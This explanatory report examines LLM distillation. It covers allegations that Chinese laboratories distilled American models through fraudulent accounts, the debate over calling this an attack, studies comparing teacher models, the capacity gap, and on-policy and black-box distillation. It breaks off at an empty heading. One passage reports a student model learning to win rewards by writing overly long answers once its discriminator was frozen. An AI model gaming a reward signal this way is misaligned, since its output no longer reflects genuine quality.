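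Some American specialists are closer to the developers' view. Fedasiuk wants to sanction laboratories that commit fraud, but he thinks distillation explains less of Chinese laboratories' progress than many in Washington believe. Citing Lambert, he says it helps them get their models started on reasoning, and he argues that they also do serious research of their own. He says DeepSeek's R1 owed its efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and that Moonshot developed its own method for coordinating many agents. He expects that stopping unauthorised distillation would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress.

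The advisory disputes this account of R1. The agencies allege that DeepSeek used American models to generate training data for R1, and that its claim to have needed very little computing power is therefore false. Both accounts could be partly right. A new training method can be a real advance even if some of the data came from a competitor's model, and the published cost of the training run would leave out what the competitor spent building that model.

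Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They are good evidence that distillation is now routine in Chinese industry, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the data. Reuters also found that Beijing encourages distillation in general, though the documents contain no instruction to distil American models. Most of this has little bearing on the officials' claim, because a paper on how to train a small model with GPT-4o's answers, for example, doesn't show how much Claude's answers improved Kimi K3.

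Benchmark scores also don't show whether distillation helped Chinese models catch up, and SCSP itself warns that "Convergence does not establish causation." On the index that SCSP uses, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies trace the campaigns back to "at least late 2024", so some of the narrowing may have happened before they began, and the gap widened again while they were supposedly under way. But American laboratories were also improving quickly in 2025, and the gap might have been wider without distillation.

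ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offers a rough comparison with the accused companies. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). This suggests that Zhang thought distillation gave a real advantage, but ByteDance differs from the accused companies in too many other ways for its results to show how large that advantage is.

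The newest evidence is that work at Z.AI and Moonshot reportedly slowed when distillation became harder. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly to blame. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work as well. These reports make it hard to argue that distillation was unimportant to either company, but they rest on anonymous sources, and Z.AI still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month.

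Constantin reports that Moonshot began distilling Google and Meta models when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. Google and Meta also publish open-weight models, so some of this distillation may have been authorised.

Because laboratories can switch teachers, the gain from distillation as a whole differs from the gain from unauthorised access to one particular model. In an invented example, a Chinese laboratory raises its score from 60 to 74 in a year with the help of Claude's answers, when it would have reached 70 with no teacher and 73 with the best open-weight one. Distillation then explains 4 of the 14 points, but unauthorised access to Claude explains only 1. Officials' statements tend not to distinguish the two. Only the laboratories could measure either effect, by training the same model with and without the data, and Just Security concludes that the public record does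 not show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory. The evidence better supports calling distillation one important factor among several than the main reason for the laboratories' progress, but nobody has ruled out the stronger claim for a specific model.

### Whether to call it an attack

Anthropic calls these campaigns "distillation attacks", and H.R. 8283 refers to "theft". *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, bases its definition on permission. It counts distillation as authorised within one company or under an open model's permissive licence. This leaves little room for common cases in between, such as a researcher who trains a small model on a few thousand GPT answers and isn't sure whether the model competes with OpenAI's products.

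On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an industry letter urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised data collection. Nvidia has a commercial reason to favour this distinction, because it sells chips to developers of open models and distils Chinese models itself. Lambert also objects to the phrase "distillation attack", because it gives a bad name to a technique that nearly every laboratory uses.

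Elon Musk's testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI supports the claim that American companies do this too. He acknowledged that his company xAI had partly used OpenAI's models in this way, and said this was general practice among AI companies. About four months later, the joint advisory listed xAI's Grok among the targets of Chinese distillation.

The testimony is evidence that Chinese companies aren't the only ones that train on competitors' output. It doesn't show that xAI used thousands of false identities, which is the conduct Fedasiuk considers wrong. He wants the government to punish the fraud but not restrict distillation itself, partly because a ban would be impossible to enforce. He cites Sokhansanj for the point that any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data.

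Fedasiuk's distinction fits the cases in Anthropic's reports well, because the accounts were fraudulent. It separates these cases from that of a developer who breaks a no-compete clause using an account in its own name. That developer may owe the provider damages but has not deceived anyone about who it is.

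## Which models make better training data

Experiments since 2024 have found that stronger models produce better training data for some tasks, but for others, models trained on the output of weaker open-weight models have beaten those trained on the output of the best closed ones. It seems reasonable to expect a model that solves more problems to write better examples, and companies that go to great lengths to collect Claude's answers evidently expect this.

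### How to compare teachers

A model trained on GPT-4's answers may beat one trained on Llama's for reasons unrelated to the teachers. Kim and colleagues point out that Alpaca and similar projects used different amounts of data, different student models and different tests. A fair comparison changes only the teacher. Every teacher gets the same prompts and seed examples and writes the same number of new examples. Each resulting dataset is used to train an identical copy of the student model, and all the students take the same tests.

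The ranking of teacher models can depend on how researchers handle wrong answers. If they keep every answer, the comparison includes each teacher's mistakes. If they keep an equal number of correct answers from each teacher, they measure how useful a correct example is but ignore that a weaker teacher produces fewer of them.

Kim and colleagues kept everything. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, measures how much of a known improvement a teacher's data can reproduce. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B both as a base model and as an Instruct version, which it had reportedly trained further on more than 10 million examples. Kim and colleagues used the base model as the student and the Instruct version as the reference. They call their measure performance gap recovered, or PGR:

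$$\text{PGR}(G,B) = \frac{s_B(\text{student}_G) - s_B(\text{base})}{s_B(\text{reference}) - s_B(\text{base})} \times 100$$

Here $G$ is the teacher, $B$ is the test, and $s_B$ is a model's score on that test. In an invented example, the base model scores 30, Meta's Instruct version scores 70, and the student scores 48 after training on the teacher's data. The student gained 18 points and the Instruct version gained 40, so the PGR is 45 per cent. A negative PGR means that the student scored lower than the base model. The comparison with the base model slightly disadvantages the student, because only the base model saw worked examples in its prompt during the test.

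### What AgoraBench found

Six teacher models each did three jobs (inventing problems, answering prompts and improving existing examples) in three subjects (mathematics, code and general instructions). Each teacher produced 10,000 examples for each of the nine combinations, and a separate student model was trained on each of the 54 resulting datasets. Another 45 students were trained to test the effects of different prompts and larger datasets, bringing the totals to 99 students and 1.26 million examples.

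| Teacher | Type | Its own average test score | PGR, inventing | PGR, answering | PGR, improving | PGR, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed | 80.9 | 46.8 | 35.2 | 6.7 | 29.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 80.5 | 24.1 | 28.8 | 17.9 | 23.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 75.4 | 25.3 | 26.9 | 5.5 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open-weight | 75.0 | 10.1 | 24.0 | −0.2 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open-weight | 69.6 | 24.9 | 21.5 | −4.1 | 14.1 |
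| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight | 50.2 | 22.8 | 19.4 | 5.6 | 15.9 |

A closed model came first in all nine combinations: GPT-4o in five, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three and GPT-4o mini in one. But the closed teachers all came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the open-weight ones were all Meta's Llama 3.1 models, so the experiment doesn't show how closed and open-weight models compare in general. All six models are also more than two years old, so a developer choosing a teacher today need not rely on the ranking.

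Kim and colleagues found no strong statistical relationship between a model's skill at solving problems and its skill at generating training data. Llama 3.1 8B had a PGR of 55.7 per cent when inventing programming problems, compared with 23.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Claude was far better at solving such problems. Among the Llama models, the smallest had the best overall result and the largest had the worst. Measurements of the data itself, such as the difficulty of the instructions and the quality of the responses, were better predictors, but they explained only about a third of the variation in the student models' results.

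The evidence for this claim is weaker than it first appears. The three models that were best at solving problems were also the three best teachers, in the same order, and only the Llama models did not fit the pattern. With six teachers, even a fairly strong relationship would be hard to detect. The totals also imply that each condition had only one student model, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

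The prompts also mattered. Kim and colleagues spent more than two hours refining each of their main prompts. When they replaced these with prompts written in under ten minutes, the average PGR fell by about 4 percentage points. Requiring output in JSON, a structured format that software can read, lowered it by about 4.5 points. Both drops are larger than the overall difference between Llama 3.1 70B and 8B.

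### Teachers in six languages

In *Polyglot Teachers*, Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026) tested the same claim outside English. Ten teachers each produced about 10,500 examples per language in Arabic, Czech, German, Spanish, Indonesian and Japanese. Each set combined three methods: inventing a prompt and its answer, translating an English prompt before answering it, and answering an existing prompt. The researchers generated every set three times, so their results depend less on chance than AgoraBench's. They trained 240 students in total.

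The teachers' ranking score combines how much their students improved in cultural knowledge, chat and mathematics, measured as PGR, with the quality of their data. Data quality is based on variety, fluency and grades from another model. A teacher can therefore rank well partly because its data scores well on these quality measures.

| Rank | Teacher | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemma 3 27B | 0.726 |
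| 2 | Aya Expanse 32B | 0.706 |
| 3 | Gemma 3 12B | 0.595 |
| 4 | Command A | 0.546 |
| 5 | Gemma 3 4B | 0.469 |
| 6 | GPT-4o mini (closed) | 0.461 |
| 7 | IBM Granite 4.0 | 0.312 |
| 8 | IBM Granite Micro | 0.304 |
| 9 | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.140 |
| 10 | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.356 |

Llama 3.1 70B came ninth, behind a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini beat the Llama models in both this study and AgoraBench, but in this study five other open-weight models beat GPT-4o mini. The closed models' lead in AgoraBench may therefore have had more to do with Llama's weakness as a teacher than with any general advantage of closed models. This study didn't include a large closed model such as GPT-4o, so its results aren't enough to settle the question.

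Neither a teacher's size nor its scores on multilingual tests significantly predicted its ranking score. Features of its data were better predictors. Longer, more varied prompts and fluent, varied responses were associated with better students, and a simple model based on these features explained about 66 per cent of the variation in results that the researchers had held back. That figure is probably too high, because the three sets from one teacher in one language are very similar, and some of them would have been in the data used to fit the model. Even so, measuring a sample of text takes much less compute than training a student on it, so a developer could use these features to rule out poor teachers early.

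The best method also depended on the language. For German, the teacher models did best when they generated both the prompt and the answer. For Arabic and Indonesian, answering existing prompts or translating English ones usually worked better.

#### Matching the teacher to the student

Miranda and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with four students. For three of them, a teacher from the student's family ranked first or second. Qwen 3 8B, for example, was the best teacher for a student built on the Qwen 3 8B base model, ahead of several much larger models. The exception was the Llama student, for which Llama's 70B model ranked only eighth of twelve teachers. The researchers recommend a teacher from the student's family as a default, provided it is good at the task. They suspect a shared family helps because related models divide text into tokens in the same way and learned from similar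 data.

GPT-4o mini ranked first as a teacher for a Gemma student but seventh for a Qwen or Llama student. Comparisons of teachers therefore need to specify the student model.

Choosing a teacher from the student's own family doesn't always help. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B did 1.94 per cent worse on a competition programming test when trained on data from the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B than when trained on its own output. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), a small Llama student gained no more from a small Qwen model's text than from its own.

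### Coding agents

Much of the newer research is about agents, models that carry out a job over many steps. A training example for an agent is a whole run: the commands the teacher model gave, the output the computer returned, and what the teacher did next.

In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had four models attempt tasks based on StackOverflow questions. They selected about 8,100 tasks that all four models had solved and trained a separate student model on each model's successful runs. They then tested the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent performs by typing commands.

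| Teacher | Its own score | Average turns per run | Score of its 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 69.4% | 3.8 | 15.4% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 20.6% |

Of the four teacher models, the best solver produced the worst 32B student, while the worst solver produced the best. The same was true of these two teachers when the student had only 8 billion parameters. Training on data from any of the four raised the 32B student's score, which had been 3.4 per cent.

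Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how often each teacher checked the relevant file or folder before acting. In DeepSeek's runs, 13.4 per cent of the actions followed such a check, compared with 2.5 per cent in Claude's. Claude often went straight to a working solution, which is efficient for Claude but gives a weaker model little to copy when its own first guess is wrong.

The researchers tested this explanation by giving Claude a two-sentence instruction to inspect the files thoroughly before changing anything. The share of its actions that followed a relevant check rose to 6.6 per cent, and its student's score rose from 15.4 to 19.5 per cent, closing about four-fifths of the gap with DeepSeek's student. Most of the apparent difference between the models was therefore a difference in working style that prompting could change. The instruction also raised Claude's own success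 rate on the researchers' tasks from 88.7 to 95.4 per cent.

The remaining evidence fits this account reasonably well. The student trained on DeepSeek's runs still did best when the researchers removed every run that contained an error message, so its advantage didn't come from seeing how to recover from mistakes. Its score fell to about 17 per cent when training skipped half of DeepSeek's relevant checks, but only to 19.1 per cent when training skipped the same number of checks at random.

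There are two reasons to be cautious about the ranking. The gap between the best and worst students is 5.2 percentage points, or fewer than five of the 89 jobs. Because the researchers used only tasks that all four teachers had solved, Claude also got no credit for harder tasks that the others couldn't do. Those tasks might be the main reason a developer pays for Claude.

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with different teachers in *OpenThoughts-Agent*. Their earlier OpenThoughts project on reasoning data had found that the choice of teacher could make a significant difference. This time they generated 10,000 runs with each teacher and trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen student on each set. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.3-Codex did best of the five teachers on the tests, but its student had the lowest average score over three tests, at 11.9 per cent. The students of Kimi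 K2.5, GLM-5 and GLM-4.7 all scored between 18 and 19 per cent.

The set-up may have favoured GLM-4.7, because Raoof and colleagues had compared 95 sources of tasks with GLM-4.7 as the teacher and chosen those that worked best. GPT-5.3-Codex might have done better with tasks chosen for it in the same way. But this doesn't easily explain why Kimi K2.5 also did well. The choice of tasks mattered even more than the choice of teacher. On a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, scores ranged from zero for students trained on the worst source of tasks to 32 per cent for those trained on the best.

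*SERA* (2026) reports that the open-weight GLM-4.5-Air was a much better teacher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the two scored about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The paper suggests that GLM's longer and more detailed reasoning traces were part of the reason. The student did significantly worse when the traces were removed from GLM's runs. If that explanation is right, a closed model could be a worse teacher because its owner hides its reasoning, however good the model is.

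#### Formatting and filtering

A teacher's data can also fail for a reason as trivial as formatting. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) found that successful runs from both Claude and the open-weight Qwen3-235B trained good students, while successful runs from OpenAI's o3-mini made the student worse. The o3-mini model often wrote its reasoning in one turn and used a tool in the next, so the student learned to produce turns that contained only reasoning and stopped using tools. After the researchers joined each piece of reasoning to the action that followed it, the same runs worked well. Without that repair, o3-mini would have looked like a bad teacher.

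Filtering can matter more than the choice between two good teachers. In *CLI-Universe* (2026), a student of Kimi-K2.6 scored 33.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and a student of DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 31.2, a difference of 2.2 points. Both teachers are open-weight. Training on 6,000 successful runs instead of all 10,000 made a difference of 5.2 points.

Training on unfiltered data can make a model worse. *SWE-OPD* (2026) describes a Qwen student model trained on every run from a stronger Qwen model, including failed and unfinished ones. Its scores fell on all three coding tests, by 1.4 to 3.1 points. The researchers expect that keeping only the successful runs would have recovered part of the loss.

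Failed runs can still be useful. Yang and colleagues trained their 32B student on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed runs, and it scored 16.1 per cent, slightly more than the student trained on 8,100 of Claude's successful runs. The 8B student scored only 3.5 per cent with the same failed runs, so the larger student seems to have been better at learning useful behaviour from unsuccessful attempts.

Longer runs don't reliably make better training data. Raoof and colleagues got their best results after they dropped every run with fewer than five turns, and the benefit remained when they matched the total amount of text. But when Yang and colleagues compared DeepSeek's shortest and longest successful runs on the same hard tasks, the longest made slightly worse training data. These findings are compatible because a minimum length removes runs that skip the checks, while the longest runs on a hard task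 also contain more errors.

### Writing proofs about software

The clearest evidence for a stronger teacher comes from a task that is very hard for most models, writing proofs that a Rust program meets its specification. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) presents VeruSyn, a method of producing training data for Verus, a tool that checks such proofs. Few people have written these proofs, so models have had few to learn from.

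The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two stages, first on 6.9 million short verified programs and then on detailed records of a stronger model working through proofs. They ran the second stage twice, once with records from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and once with records from OpenAI's o4-mini. The test had 560 proof tasks from real software systems, and a model passed a task if any of its 100 attempts was correct.

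| Records in the second stage | Tasks solved | Tasks solved after rounds of debugging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 20% |
| From o4-mini | 15% | 22% |
| From Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 49% |

Training on Sonnet's records more than doubled the student's score, while training on o4-mini's added almost nothing. The teachers' own results differed by a similar amount, with Sonnet solving 46 per cent of the tasks without debugging and o4-mini 15 per cent. Both teachers are closed, so although the experiment shows the effect of a stronger teacher, it doesn't test whether an open-weight one would do worse.

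Some of the effect may have come from the number of examples. VeruSyn keeps only records that end in a correct proof. Sonnet attempted 2,000 of the short programs once each and succeeded with 871. A weaker teacher would normally succeed less often, and the researchers don't report how many records o4-mini supplied. If it solved a quarter as many tasks, its student would have had far less to learn from, even if each record was just as good.

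This may explain why VeruSyn and the terminal experiment seem to disagree. Yang and colleagues gave every student the same number of successful examples on tasks that all the teachers could do, which removed the main advantage of a strong teacher. Together, the two results suggest that a teacher has to solve the task fairly often, but that beyond this point, how it presents its work can matter more than additional ability. Several open-weight models may now meet that standard for Verus proofs, because Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025 and the best open-weight models now trail the closed ones by only a few months.

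### Reasoning about documents

Recent comparisons of reasoning data mostly leave out closed models, probably because the models' owners usually hide the full traces. Even so, these comparisons show that teacher models are hard to rank.

In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) changed the names and numbers in long documents so that a teacher model had to read the text instead of relying on memory. They then generated about 10,000 questions on the documents. They had three teachers answer the same questions and trained a separate copy of the same Qwen student on each teacher's answers. They tested the students on CL-bench, which asks a model to apply the rules and facts in a long document.

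The second-strongest teacher produced the best student. The student model scored 13.7 per cent before training and 22.8 after training on data from Qwen3.8-2.4T, which itself scored 23.9. Kimi K3 scored higher, at 27.0, but its student reached only 19.7. GLM-5.2 scored 20.9 and its student 19.8.

Qwen may have been the better teacher because its reasoning was longer. Its traces on the test had a median length of 7,850 tokens, compared with 3,764 for Kimi, and each student's traces were almost the same length as its teacher's. Kimi can reach a correct answer with little reasoning, but its student copied the short reasoning without having Kimi's ability. Qwen may also have been the better teacher because the student was a Qwen model too. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

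Further training also reduced the difference. The researchers put the GLM-taught and Qwen-taught students through reinforcement learning on the same questions, after which their CL-bench scores were 24.5 and 24.6. A developer who already plans to use reinforcement learning may therefore have less reason to worry about which model teaches the student first. On a related test built from everyday situations, however, the Qwen-taught student still led by 13.8 to 9.1.

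The ranking also depended on the skill tested. Before reinforcement learning, the GLM-taught student was worse at following instructions than the untrained model, while the Qwen-taught student had improved greatly on one such test. But the GLM-taught student did better than the Qwen-taught student on two of three coding tests. CL-bench results alone would not have shown either difference.

### Choosing a teacher for a particular task

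| Task | Open-weight against closed teachers | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing, answering and improving short examples | Closed teachers led in 2024 | The only open-weight teachers were Llama 3.1 models |
| Chat, culture and mathematics in six languages | Five open-weight teachers beat GPT-4o mini | No large closed model took part |
| Coding agents | Open-weight teachers led in three studies, and both kinds worked well in a fourth | Prompts, formatting and the selection of tasks |
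| Proofs about software | Not compared | A stronger closed teacher beat a weaker one, but perhaps with more examples |
| Reasoning about long documents | Not compared | Trace length and model family affect the ranking |

None of these studies tested teacher models as graders, which is what the company with the message classifier needs. The company could run its own test by having staff label a few hundred messages by urgency, asking several models to label the same messages, and choosing the model that agrees with the staff most often.

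The university group has no strong reason to expect a good open-weight teacher to produce a worse student than a closed one. In AgoraBench, the best closed teacher recovered about twice as much as the best Llama model when generating new mathematics problems (20.6 per cent against 10.4), but today's open-weight models are much stronger. The group can also remove many of a weaker teacher's mistakes by checking the final answers.

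A company building a general assistant should probably use more than one teacher. The best teacher varied by language, job and skill, and NVIDIA already uses different teachers for different subjects. The company doesn't have to design a new process for each teacher. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) describes a system its researchers developed with Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they replaced Gemini with an open-weight Qwen model, the full system still beat the simpler versions they tested.

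All three developers could run a small trial before paying for a full dataset. In Wu and colleagues' work, the first 1,000 examples gave the student about 70 per cent of the improvement it got from all 9,625. A developer could therefore have three or four teachers answer the same 1,000 tasks, train a copy of the student on each teacher's answers, and repeat the training to see how much the scores vary by chance. The developer should also tune the prompt for each teacher, because Claude would have looked like a much worse teacher of terminal work if Yang and colleagues had stopped at their first prompt.

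## What a student cannot learn from a closed model's text

Even with a well-chosen teacher and a tuned prompt, the student won't learn everything the teacher can do. Sometimes the student lacks the knowledge or the size to learn from the teacher's text, and an equally strong open-weight teacher wouldn't help. In other cases the provider withholds useful information, such as token probabilities or the reasoning trace.

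### Style without knowledge

In early 2023, several projects reported that models trained on ChatGPT's answers were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

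The same students did badly on tests of knowledge. On Natural Questions, which asks about facts found in Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 31, and the shared conversations made both LLaMA students worse than they had been before training:

| Student | Before training | After broad conversations | After 6,000 questions similar to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

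The students had learned ChatGPT's style very well. On questions that ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also gave a list 13 per cent of the time, the most heavily trained student 81 per cent, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83 per cent. Crowd workers who didn't know the subject could easily assume this confident, well-organised writing was accurate.

Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its knowledge from its initial training, which uses roughly a thousand times more text than later training. They argue that later training mainly teaches the model how to use that knowledge. If a teacher's answers contain facts the student has never learned, the student may learn to guess. The 6,000 targeted questions worked better because they covered one narrow skill. For broad ability, starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding conversations.

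Training on reasoning traces later gave much better results. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, the model solved 8 before this training and 15 afterwards, compared with 18 for Gemini. It solved 17 when software made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

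The 1,000 examples can't have taught the student much mathematics, especially as only 53.6 per cent of them had correct answers. The Qwen model probably already knew the mathematics and learned from Gemini to work for longer and check its steps. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that training on long traces mostly changed how likely a student was to use words such as "wait" and "but". Using these words is a matter of style too, but a model that stops to reread the question will get more answers right.

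Muennighoff and colleagues also used a much stronger student than the 2023 models, so the difference isn't all due to the traces. Their choice of questions mattered too. Compared with training on the 1,000 they chose, using a random 1,000 from their collection gave much worse results, and using all 59,000 gave no substantial improvement.

### When the teacher is too strong for the student

A stronger teacher can produce a worse student if the student is too weak to imitate it, a problem known as the capacity gap. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured this with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Their students had the teacher's full token probabilities, so the gap isn't caused by a provider's restrictions. They fitted this formula to the results:

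$$L_S = L_T + L_T^{-k}\,\bigl(1+r^{1/f}\bigr)^{-cf}\,\bigl(A N_S^{-a}+B D_S^{-b}\bigr)^{g}, \qquad r=\frac{L_T}{d\,\widetilde{L}_S}$$

- $L_S$ is the student's loss on ordinary text after distillation, and $L_T$ is the teacher's.
- $\widetilde{L}_S$ is the loss the student would have reached by training on ordinary text instead, and $r$ compares the teacher's loss with it.
- $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens in its training.
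- The other symbols are constants fitted to the data.

A better teacher has a lower loss, $L_T$, which reduces the first term. But the second term, which measures how badly the student imitates the teacher, grows as $L_T$ falls. Beyond some point the second term grows faster than the first shrinks, and the student gets worse. A larger student, or one with more training text, can benefit from a better teacher before this happens. The teacher's size doesn't appear in the formula because it affects the student only through $L_T$.

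Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary training always catches up with distillation given enough text and computing power. Distillation saves effort when a good teacher already exists, but it doesn't raise the limit on what a model of a given size can learn. Their experiments covered initial training on web text, so they are only indirect evidence about a student trained on a few thousand worked answers.

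Li and colleagues studied that case. They trained students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems, using either long reasoning traces from one Qwen model or short solutions from another of the same size. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests:

| Qwen2.5 student | After long traces | After short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
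| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short solutions, and larger ones did better with long traces. Llama students showed the same pattern. Specialisation also mattered, since long traces disadvantaged a 1.5B mathematics model much less than a general model of the same size. Mixing one part long traces with four parts short solutions raised the 3B student's score to 45.9, higher than either type alone. Mixing may not always help, because *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites other work in which even a small amount of long-trace data sharply reduced small students' scores.

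Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, found a serious omission in this experiment. Li and colleagues hadn't compared the students' scores before and after training. When Kajitsuka and colleagues did so using the same data, most of the students had got worse, whichever teacher they learned from. The experiment had therefore mostly compared how much each teacher's data harmed a model that was already good at mathematics. Li and colleagues had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which removed the stronger teacher's extra correct answers.

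Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the students had much room to improve, and used all of each teacher's correct answers for training. They saw signs of a capacity gap in 8 of the 11 tasks where training reliably helped when they compared 14B and 72B teachers, but in only 2 of 10 when they compared short and long reasoning. Where one teacher was much better at a task, its students did as well as the other teacher's students or better, mostly because they had more correct examples to train on.

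The capacity gap is therefore real, but a developer can usually manage it. These results come mainly from single training runs with small tests, so I would run a trial before choosing a weaker teacher because of them. The trial should include the student's score before training.

### What one sampled token leaves out

Suppose a shirt costs £40 after a 20 per cent discount, and a model has to find the original price. It can start with "Divide" (40 by 0.8), "Let" (the price be x) or "Add" (20 per cent to 40, which is wrong). The probabilities below are invented. The last two columns show the target probability minus the student's own, which is how strongly one training step pushes the student's score for each token up or down.

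| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push from full probabilities | Push from one sample, "Divide" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Let | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Add | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

A student trained on the teacher's full probabilities learns to use "Let" more often. Training on the single sample "Divide" treats it as the only right answer, so the student learns to use "Let" less often, even though the teacher uses "Let" three times as often as the student does. One time in ten, the sample would be "Add", and the student would learn the mistake.

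Many samples would correct these errors, as with the question about Australia's capital. But a long solution soon reaches a point that no other solution in the dataset has reached, so the student has only one sample of what comes next. The company with the message classifier loses much less, because each label is a single choice from a short list and the company can have the teacher label a doubtful message several times.

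### How a teacher can score the student's own attempts

A closed model's text also contains only the teacher's own work, so a student that makes an early mistake its teacher never makes has no example of what to do next. One error can then lead to others. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into.

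On-policy distillation trains the student on its own attempts instead:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The developer runs that answer through the teacher, which writes nothing but gives the probability it would have assigned to each of the student's tokens.
3. Software gives each token a reward, the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely, and the student tries again.

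In symbols, the reward for the token $y_t$ is

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's probability, $\pi_\theta$ is the student's, $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far. If the student starts the shirt problem with "Add", the reward is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.39. If it starts with "Let", the reward is log(0.3/0.1), or about +1.10. The student learns which step was wrong, whereas a mark for the final answer would tell it only that something was.

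Thinking Machines describes a student model that treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher's scores penalise the words that begin the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer follows predictably from the text before it.

On-policy distillation can work very well. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter student that scored 55.0 on AIME 2024 after training on a teacher's text. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4 in 1,800 hours. In a similar experiment, Thinking Machines raised a student's score from 60 to 70 per cent with about 77,000 prompts. It estimates that training on the teacher's text alone would have needed about 2 million, assuming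 an earlier trend continued.

Some versions of the method compare more of the teacher's probabilities at each position. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses the 16 tokens to which the student assigns the highest probabilities. The version in the steps above needs only one number per token, and *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted.

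Anyone who runs an open-weight model can get the probabilities it assigns to a student's answers. For example, LMSYS (2026) describes training software that sends the student's answers to a teacher on the developer's own servers. To provide the same information, a closed service would have to score text that its model didn't write. Some services return the probabilities of their model's own output, but that isn't enough. According to *SODA* (2026), developers who distil from closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude get only the generated text.

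Even with open weights, the method is much harder to apply when the teacher and student divide text into tokens differently. It also can't reward a good answer that the student never writes. When Thinking Machines wanted a model to know its internal documents, it first had to train the model on them.

#### A partial substitute for closed models

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to train a student on its own attempts using only a closed model's text. Another model, the discriminator, learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The student gets a higher reward the more its answer resembles the teacher's, and the discriminator keeps learning as the student improves. When the researchers froze the discriminator, the student soon learned to earn high rewards by writing overly long answers.

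With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, the new method raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student's score on a chat test from 50.0 to 52.1, while ordinary training on the same teacher's answers raised it to 50.6. Human judges also usually preferred the new method's answers. But the discriminator gives only one score for a whole answer, so the student still doesn't learn which step was wrong. The method also rewards the student for resembling the teacher, so it could have the same weakness that Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023.

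### Hidden reasoning traces

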